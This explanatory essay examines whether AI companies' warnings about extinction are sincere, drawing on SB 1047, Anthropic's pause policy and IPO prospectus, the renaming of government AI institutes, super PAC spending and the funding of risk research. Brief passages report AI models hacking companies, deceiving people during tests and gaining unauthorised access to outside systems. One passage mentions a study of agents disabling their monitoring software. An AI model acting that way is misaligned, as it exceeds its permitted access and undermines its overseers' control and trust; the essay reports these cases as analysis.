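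But the same reputation has hurt Anthropic in Washington. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that the company has told investors that its leaders' statements on safety and regulation have drawn criticism from influential politicians, and that it could face investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and visa problems for its staff. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan explains that Anthropic had refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that the company will sometimes lose business over a principle, or over a reputation for having principles, but it wasn't about extinction, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings about extinction are sincere.

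### The companies that play it down

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the industry, thinks the self-interest explanation can't account for how most technology companies behave. In December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology companies, and all nine had benefited greatly from the AI boom. If talk of extinction served their interests, their leaders should have been among its keenest promoters. Lovely examined their statements and found that Elon Musk was the only current leader among them who explicitly called AI an existential risk.

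The others mostly dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought fear of an AI overlord was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. In 2026 Huang was still calling the frontier labs' fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*.

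Lovely's survey is strong evidence against an industry-wide campaign of fear, but much weaker evidence against such a campaign by OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have existing customers to reassure, whereas a young lab with no profits has to persuade investors to put in billions of dollars. One reader told Lovely that Altman had behaved exactly like someone who used fear to attract money and dropped it when it became inconvenient. Lovely largely agreed that some people had exploited these fears, but he guessed that Altman had meant his original warnings.

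An employee of a frontier lab observed in an online discussion that junior staff, whose remarks get less scrutiny, talk about extinction more than executives do. This would be strange if the warnings were advertising, but it is what the understatement explanation predicts. The employee did, however, have a reason to defend his colleagues' sincerity. He also thought that executives typically grow quieter about extinction as their companies face more commercial pressure, and Lovely had noticed the same trend.

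Amodei fitted this pattern in October 2024, when he published a long essay about how much AI could improve the world, but his warnings have since grown stronger. In 2025 he said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" because powerful systems were getting closer. Anthropic was worth $61 billion at the time. By September 2026, when he called for the whole industry to slow down, its latest private valuation was $965 billion. Commercial success therefore doesn't always make an executive more reassuring, though his critics would say that he had found a way to profit from alarm.

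### Altman's changing testimony

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to advertise, and in a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. He later had good commercial reasons to say such things, but they can't explain why he said them first. (He also joked that year that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.)

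On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman recommended to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI systems above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke those licences. Senator Richard Blumenthal read back Altman's 2015 sentence calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his greatest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that he didn't think this was Altman's worst fear and asked for a real answer. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", but still didn't mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

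His hesitation fits poorly with the idea that he was using extinction to sell. He had the attention of the Senate and the national press, and a senator had practically prompted him to bring it up. His licensing proposal fits the self-interest explanation better, although he said the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects. OpenAI was also lobbying in Europe to lighten its own obligations under the AI Act, as Time magazine reported that June, so it seemed to favor regulation in general more than specific rules it would soon have to follow.

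In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. The licensing agency he had proposed in 2023 would have had roughly that power. He may have changed his mind after watching regulators for two years. But both times, his testimony also suited the committee. The senators of 2023 worried that they had regulated social media too late, and the committee chairman in 2025 wanted to beat China.

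Altman changed his public position again in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that he echoed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown and signalled that OpenAI wouldn't go ahead with its share listing while safety risks were mounting. In the same week, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations. These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence of belief than public statements are. They also followed a series of incidents in which AI models had hacked companies and deceived people during testing, so Altman had new evidence to respond to. But a model that ignores its instructions is a legal liability and a poor product, so a company with no fear of extinction might also have held it back.

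### California's SB 1047

In 2024, AI companies had a chance to support a binding California law on catastrophic risk. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to expensive modifications of them. Only start-ups with hundreds of millions of dollars could train a model that large.

The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the models under their control, and hire an outside auditor every year, but not to obtain a licence. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and let the state attorney general sue.

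OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should deal with such risks instead. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise any specific provision, and that the law would cover anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when legislators proposed some.

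Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, called it a tough call and said that California should probably pass it. Anthropic initially asked for changes, including removing a proposed state agency and penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm. The legislature made many of these changes, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain.

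Anthropic's position has annoyed people on both sides. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses it of building a reputation for supporting strong oversight while opposing enforcement before harm occurs, independent agencies and mandatory safety plans. If a company really believes the harm might be extinction, enforcement afterwards is of little use. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked and that the state might lock in bad ones. Its position is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest, but a company that wanted only to avoid regulation could have joined OpenAI and Google in opposing the bill.

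The dispute over SB 1047 counts against the regulatory-capture theory. The bill exempted small developers, so it couldn't have crushed them directly, but Ng and LeCun feared that it would discourage large companies from releasing open models. That would have benefited closed labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had signed the extinction statement, yet both companies opposed the bill. Their reluctance to be sued explains this opposition, but not why their leaders had warned of extinction.

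On 9 September more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI publicly asked Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for them. Those working for OpenAI, Google or Meta were contradicting their employer, and any who owned shares were supporting a rule that might reduce the value of those shares. The understatement explanation predicts this kind of gap between staff and company. But the signatories, like the thirteen people behind the right-to-warn letter, were a tiny fraction of the workforce, and some had already left their companies. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it ignored dangerous uses of smaller models and could give the public a false sense of security.

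### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had already adopted its own rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy. First published in September 2023, it committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. Keeping that promise could be very expensive. The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that one critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The article also points out that the original text let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

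Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. A version in October 2024 replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned the unconditional commitment to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while others raced ahead.

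Kaplan's argument is reasonable. If Anthropic stopped and three less careful companies carried on, the world might be no safer, and Anthropic would lose its influence over the others. But a company that had never intended to pause could make the same argument. The risk of falling behind was also as obvious in 2023 as in 2026. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic had far more revenue and investment to lose by keeping the promise.

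The same logic appears in Amodei's September 2026 essay, which called for the industry to pace itself. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's share prospectus as confirming that it will accept outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only if everyone does. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI faster, which is one of its researchers' biggest worries.

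One measure of a company's commitment to safety is the share of its resources it devotes to it. Anthropic disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Anthropic is short of computing power, so this takes needed capacity away from other work. The share still seems small for a company whose chief executive thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity, although some safety research needs more people than computers.

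### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

When a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it publishes a prospectus that describes its business and lists the risks to investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters reviewed a draft in September 2026, and the full document became public on 26 October. Newspapers treated the warning as an extraordinary confession.

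The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing took up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives its length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The risk section in the earlier filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, was about 38 pages long.

The law gives companies strong reasons to write such lists of risks. A rule reproduced in the National Law Review requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky". If the prospectus omits something important, investors who lose money can sue without proving that the company intended to deceive them, but they are very unlikely to sue over a prospectus that overstates the risks.

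Warning of catastrophe in a prospectus could help protect an AI company from shareholder lawsuits over disasters short of human extinction. Suppose a model shuts down a hospital network, Anthropic's share price halves, and a lawyer discovers that its executives had discussed catastrophe in interviews but left it out of the prospectus. Anthropic eventually raised $81.3 billion. If omitting the warning created even a one in ten thousand chance of losing a tenth of that sum, the expected cost would be about $800,000, whereas printing the warning costs nothing.

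Research on disclosure supports this reasoning. Hanley and Hoberg (2011), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, found that strong disclosure effectively protected companies against every kind of lawsuit they examined. Accounting researchers have also found that courts and regulators are less likely to object to long and unspecific risk sections. Companies have evidently noticed this. In 2020 the SEC changed its rules, partly to discourage generic warnings, in *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*. But the average risk section in the annual reports of 434 large companies then grew from 12.2 to 13.7 pages, according to Deloitte and USC Marshall's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*.

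Listing every risk can also hurt a company. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) describes how standard wording can lose companies money and attract the lawsuits it is meant to prevent. According to *the risk in disclosing risk factors*, some courts have held that calling something a future risk implies that it hasn't happened yet, so a company must be careful to admit what has already gone wrong. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. That admission is much more informative than the sentence about humanity, because it describes particular events and Anthropic could get into trouble for describing them falsely.

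An article on the website The State of AI took a different view shortly before the filing. It argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and that the company would now have to write down its beliefs in a document that its officers and directors sign. People do choose their words carefully when they can be sued for them, but the threat of a lawsuit mostly discourages them from understating risks. Promising that AI was safe would have exposed Anthropic to serious legal risk, so such a promise would have been strong evidence of what the company believed. A warning is much weaker evidence because it carries little of that risk.

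The law can't be the whole explanation, because other AI developers are subject to it too. In 2024 Meta, Microsoft and Google warned investors about misinformation, copyright claims and harm to human rights, according to Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024). Wang and Soni note that few companies, if any, had ever suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction. Anthropic probably did so because of what its people had already said. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% was public, and in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Lawyers could hardly leave out a risk that senior staff were discussing on social media. The warning in the prospectus is thus mostly a consequence of those earlier statements, and we shouldn't count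 it as separate evidence.

The document's tone is perhaps more revealing than its content. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the alignment problem as fairly ordinary and plays the danger down "quite a lot". The company attributes the gravest concern to researchers and policymakers in general, although it acknowledges that people "within our organization" share it. If Anthropic were using extinction to impress investors, this document would have been the place to do it. Its staff were blunter on social media than the company was with prospective shareholders, as one would expect if the company were understating the risk. Nervous lawyers would probably have produced the same tone, but their caution is one of the ways a company understates risk.

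Despite the warning, Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity."* (2026). Investors may still have believed the warning. A shareholder who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction can sensibly ignore it when deciding what to pay, because if it happens he will be dead whether he bought Anthropic shares or government bonds. For the same reason, telling investors about extinction hurts a company's share price less than telling them about a lawsuit or a lost customer.

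### Meta's change of tone

For years Meta was the clearest example of a company that played down the risk. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the danger, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Two years later Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. LeCun spent much of the next decade telling people not to worry. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, though he conceded that it would raise new safety concerns.

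In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on social media that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of self-improving machines, according to Common Dreams. He rejected the assumption that superintelligence was inevitable and said the industry would probably have to depart from its "default path".

Meta's earlier silence is somewhat hard to explain by self-interest. If warnings helped sell AI, Meta passed up free advertising for a decade. Defenders of this explanation could answer that Meta gave its models away, so it had more to lose from regulation than from a lack of publicity, and that it now has a frontier lab to promote. Meta may also have sincerely changed its mind, since AI systems could do far more in 2026 than in 2016.

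But Wang may not have changed his mind. In March 2025, a few months before he joined Meta, he co-wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that AI systems that automated AI research could escape human control. LeCun had left Meta and remained unconvinced. Much of the change in the company's tone could therefore have come from replacing a prominent sceptic with someone who was already worried.

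Wang's post didn't commit Meta to anything. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of it but noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian favored an immediate stop to training new frontier models and a negotiated international agreement with China. Wang would have had more to lose by proposing that, and readers would have learned more about how worried he was.

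## How governments and parties change the language of AI risk

Governments pay for some AI research, test companies' models and decide which outside experts to consult, so researchers have reason to notice which words officials use. Those words changed several times between 2023 and 2026. Some institutions were renamed but carried on much as before, while others also changed their work.

### From "safety" to "opportunity"

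In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Six days earlier Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had spoken publicly about the risk of extinction, though he added that people needn't lose sleep over it. The 28 countries at the summit and the European Union used more cautious language in their joint statement, which didn't include the words "extinction" or "existential". The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that some of the danger came from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

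China and the United States both had to accept the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, so its mild language is weak evidence of how worried any one government was. The declaration still made loss of control a respectable subject, because researchers who raised it could now cite 28 governments. That same week, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test frontier models.

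Fifteen months later, US Vice President JD Vance told a successor summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (transcript in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Roll Call, 2025). Like Ng and LeCun, he argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* leads with his remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes a qualification that got less attention, that he didn't mean all concerns about safety should "go out the window".

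The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI development, and Britain didn't sign it either (Fortune, 2025). Three weeks before Vance's speech, President Trump had revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results for the most powerful models. The speech itself changed no rules, but in it Vance told other governments how the administration intended to talk about its new policy.

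### The British and American institutes

Three days after Vance spoke, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that its work "won't change", but the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Experts quoted in LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) feared that the government was abandoning safety for national security. AI Now (2025) objected that the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory turned its attention to military uses of AI.

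Research on loss of control continued after the institute was renamed. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and he cited a report led by Yoshua Bengio. A letter commits a minister to little, but that July the institute also launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The renaming therefore hurt British researchers who studied bias more than those who worried about extinction.

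In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In a Commerce Department statement, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". FedScoop wrote that the body's primary role looked "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models and deal with the industry. But Lutnick also gave it the new tasks of comparing American systems with those of adversaries and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

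Lutnick also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers can demonstrate that a model can hack by letting it attack a practice network, but nobody can demonstrate in advance that a future model would overpower humanity. An official who took "demonstrable" literally could therefore exclude the scenario behind most warnings of extinction without arguing that it was unlikely. It is unclear from the statement whether Lutnick meant it that way, and preferring testable risks is also ordinary scientific caution.

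### Changes to American research agreements

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, also works with universities and companies through a consortium. Members sign a research agreement, so a change in its wording reaches individual scientists directly.

In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to partners of the safety institute. According to a repost of the article, EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also removed the development of tools for tracing where content came from and for labelling synthetic content, so the practical work changed as well as the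 language. Speaking to WIRED, a researcher at one partner organisation criticised the changes but refused to be named for fear of reprisal.

In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium. The National (2026) reports that NIST wanted the group to focus on "AI innovation and adoption" and to help carry out Trump's AI plan. According to NIST, existing members didn't have to reapply but did have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. But NIST also restarted a task group on chemical and biological security, and ANSI (2026) lists another on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". NIST was evidently still willing to work on subjects that had sounded political under the old headings when they were presented as measurement problems.

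When a university signs the amendment to keep its place, its staff learn which words the government prefers, even though signing doesn't mean the university endorses the government's view of AI risk.

### From official wording to researchers' speech

Suppose a professor wants to study whether AI agents switch off the software that monitors them. She could tell a worried philanthropist that the project reduces the risk of extinction, or tell a government agency that it protects American companies against insider threats. Both could be accurate descriptions of the same experiment. If most of her money comes from the agency, she will probably get into the habit of using the language of security, even in talks and interviews. Her audience may think she is less worried about extinction than she is.

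Access to officials creates a similar incentive. A researcher who wants to brief a minister has reason to speak in terms the minister already accepts, even if no money is involved.

Published texts show people adjusting their emphasis in this way. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors published in March 2025, arranged its recommendations under deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Hendrycks, whose center had organised the extinction statement, had hardly changed his mind, since the paper still warned about loss of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, used similar language when CAISI was created. Its response, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute's survival under a new name as a sign of bipartisan support for "maintaining U.S. leadership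 in AI".

Dario Amodei's public language about AI changed within a week. After the Paris summit, he called it a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about the risks. Three days later, in the British government's announcement of the renamed institute and a partnership with Anthropic, he talked about improving public services and promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations, but didn't mention extinction. Few people would bring it up in a press release about a new partnership, so the omission suggests tact more than fear.

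These documents show what people wrote, but we can only infer why. The anonymous researcher's account in WIRED's report is closer to direct evidence because the researcher feared retaliation, though for criticizing the government rather than for talking about extinction. Stronger evidence would be a grant proposal in which someone had replaced "extinction" with "security" between drafts, along with an email explaining why.

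"Security" may also have become the more accurate word. In his letter, Kyle wrote that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. If models had become much better at hacking, researchers would have talked more about hacking under any government. Comparing researchers who depend on government contracts with similar researchers who don't could help separate the explanations. If evidence drove the change, both groups should have adopted the new vocabulary at about the same pace. If officials drove it, researchers with government contracts should have adopted it first, soon after the change of administration.

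### Money in the 2026 midterms

Companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules, mainly through super PACs. These are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, said it aimed to "quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI might overpower humanity. Another group, Public First, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future.

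| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure of $79 million for all AI super PACs, from a tracker that covers only House and Senate races. State races probably account for some of the difference. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

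Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks because the group mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because an organisation with $20 million for its other activities can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns.

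The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's law on frontier AI and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Voters learned very little from the ads about the dispute behind them. Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* describes one that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration enforcement agency ICE. A co-founder of Palantir had supported the group behind the ad, and Bores said he had left the company over its work for ICE, as NBC News reported. Public First's affiliate answered that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat.

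Other ads followed the same approach. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One promoted a Utah Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". A pro-Gober ad didn't mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). Public First Action's first ad did discuss technology, but its topics were children's online safety and a national framework for AI, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). A Republican PAC praised a Nebraska senator for trying to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries.

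None of these ads was about extinction, so over $100 million of spending by people who disagree about AI risk did little to inform the public about that risk. Consultants presumably choose whatever subjects persuade voters, so the ads don't show what the donors believe.

The spending may have influenced politicians more. Josh Vlasto, who helped run Leading the Future, said that Bores "just happened to be first", which other candidates could take as a warning. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

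If so, the intimidation worked poorly. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate, accepted the group's help and then endorsed state AI regulation. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already cancelled a planned $25 million donation after an outcry from employees, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

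Democrats did well nearly everywhere that night, and voters in many places were angry about data centres, so neither side can claim that the results show what voters think about existential risk.

### Official reactions in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 led researchers at several labs to say publicly that AI might kill everyone. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. The government had already clashed with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which gave the official a reason for hostility unrelated to the evidence. He could still have been right that the researchers were frightening one another.

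Days later, Trump rejected calls for guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, Axios reported. He addressed who should have power over AI, but not whether the researchers were right about the danger. Beijing called the warnings fearmongering. A government that wants to catch up in AI has reason to distrust American calls for everyone to slow down.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, took the opposite side and had been calling since December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres. His reasons included lost jobs and the concentration of wealth, but he also cited experts who feared that superintelligent machines could escape human control. Sanders already wanted to restrain large technology companies, so he could easily add the risk of extinction to his case. Neither his politics nor the Pentagon's quarrel with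 Anthropic shows that the argument is wrong.

Within weeks the White House was using some of the worried researchers' terms. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing called an AI dialogue in its statement, according to Reuters. Four days later Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an "Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

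The language changed more than the policy did. Screening of frontier models by US intelligence agencies was still voluntary in November, TVW reported. Officials' use of "superintelligence" is also ambiguous, because Mark Zuckerberg had used the word to advertise a product while others used it to describe a threat.

### Whether concern follows party lines

American politicians increasingly talk as though AI risk were a partisan issue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats won by running against the AI industry, whose biggest donors gave mainly to Republicans. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, attacked "tech titans" who warned that their own products risked human extinction while they built bunkers. A scientist who gives the same warning may now sound like a Democrat to some listeners.

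Views on AI regulation do not divide neatly by party. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. That September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control. A month later Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden, both signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Leading the Future and Public First each ran separate arms for Republicans and Democrats, which suggests that neither party had settled on a position.

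Ordinary voters were even less divided, at least in 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been more worried in Pew's earlier surveys. That spring, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. The clearest partisan gap in Pew's results was over trust. About 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, as one would expect with a Republican in the White House.

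In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters, too many to be Democrats alone, said that AI would do society more harm than good. Even if 55% of voters had backed Democrats and all of them had given this answer, about a quarter of the others would have had to agree. This is only a minimum, so a wide partisan gap could still have opened since 2025.

None of these questions was about extinction. A Republican farmer who objects to a data centre next to his land and a Democratic illustrator who has lost her clients would both count as concerned, even if neither has a view on superintelligence. The polls therefore show that worry about AI in general hadn't split along party lines by mid-2025, but not whether belief in existential risk had. Researchers' beliefs could also follow a different pattern from the public's.

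## Who pays for research on AI risk, and what the money affects

A handful of rich donors pay for most of the independent research on catastrophic risk from AI, and several of them have owned part of an AI company. Their research funding could affect the work in four ways. It determines who can work on the subject full time and influences which questions they study. It may also make researchers reluctant to criticise their donors, and it may change their conclusions. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others, and critics often treat proof that a donor chose which researchers to fund as proof that the money changed those researchers' opinions.

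### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of research on AI risk. It mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

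| Funder | Who is behind it | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Several donors, whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Part-owner of OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
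| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

These figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants. Its compiler says many are best guesses and warns that some money may be counted twice. The 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because the bulletin counts grants differently. Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total, which includes the smaller funders on the bulletin's list. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026, but the three largest funders will still supply about nine-tenths of the money. A researcher whom all three reject will therefore have few other places to apply.

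Coefficient Giving in turn depends on one couple for most of its money. In 2025 it directed about $1 billion across all its causes, of which just over $200 million came from other donors.

Governments spend less. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI institute in 2023, and Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in its first year. The labs also employ many safety researchers but don't publish comparable spending totals.

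### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) points out that many of the people who pay to reduce the harms of AI are also speeding up the industry. In 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic took part. Four of the six funders in the table are therefore connected to that round, and a fifth owns a large part of OpenAI.

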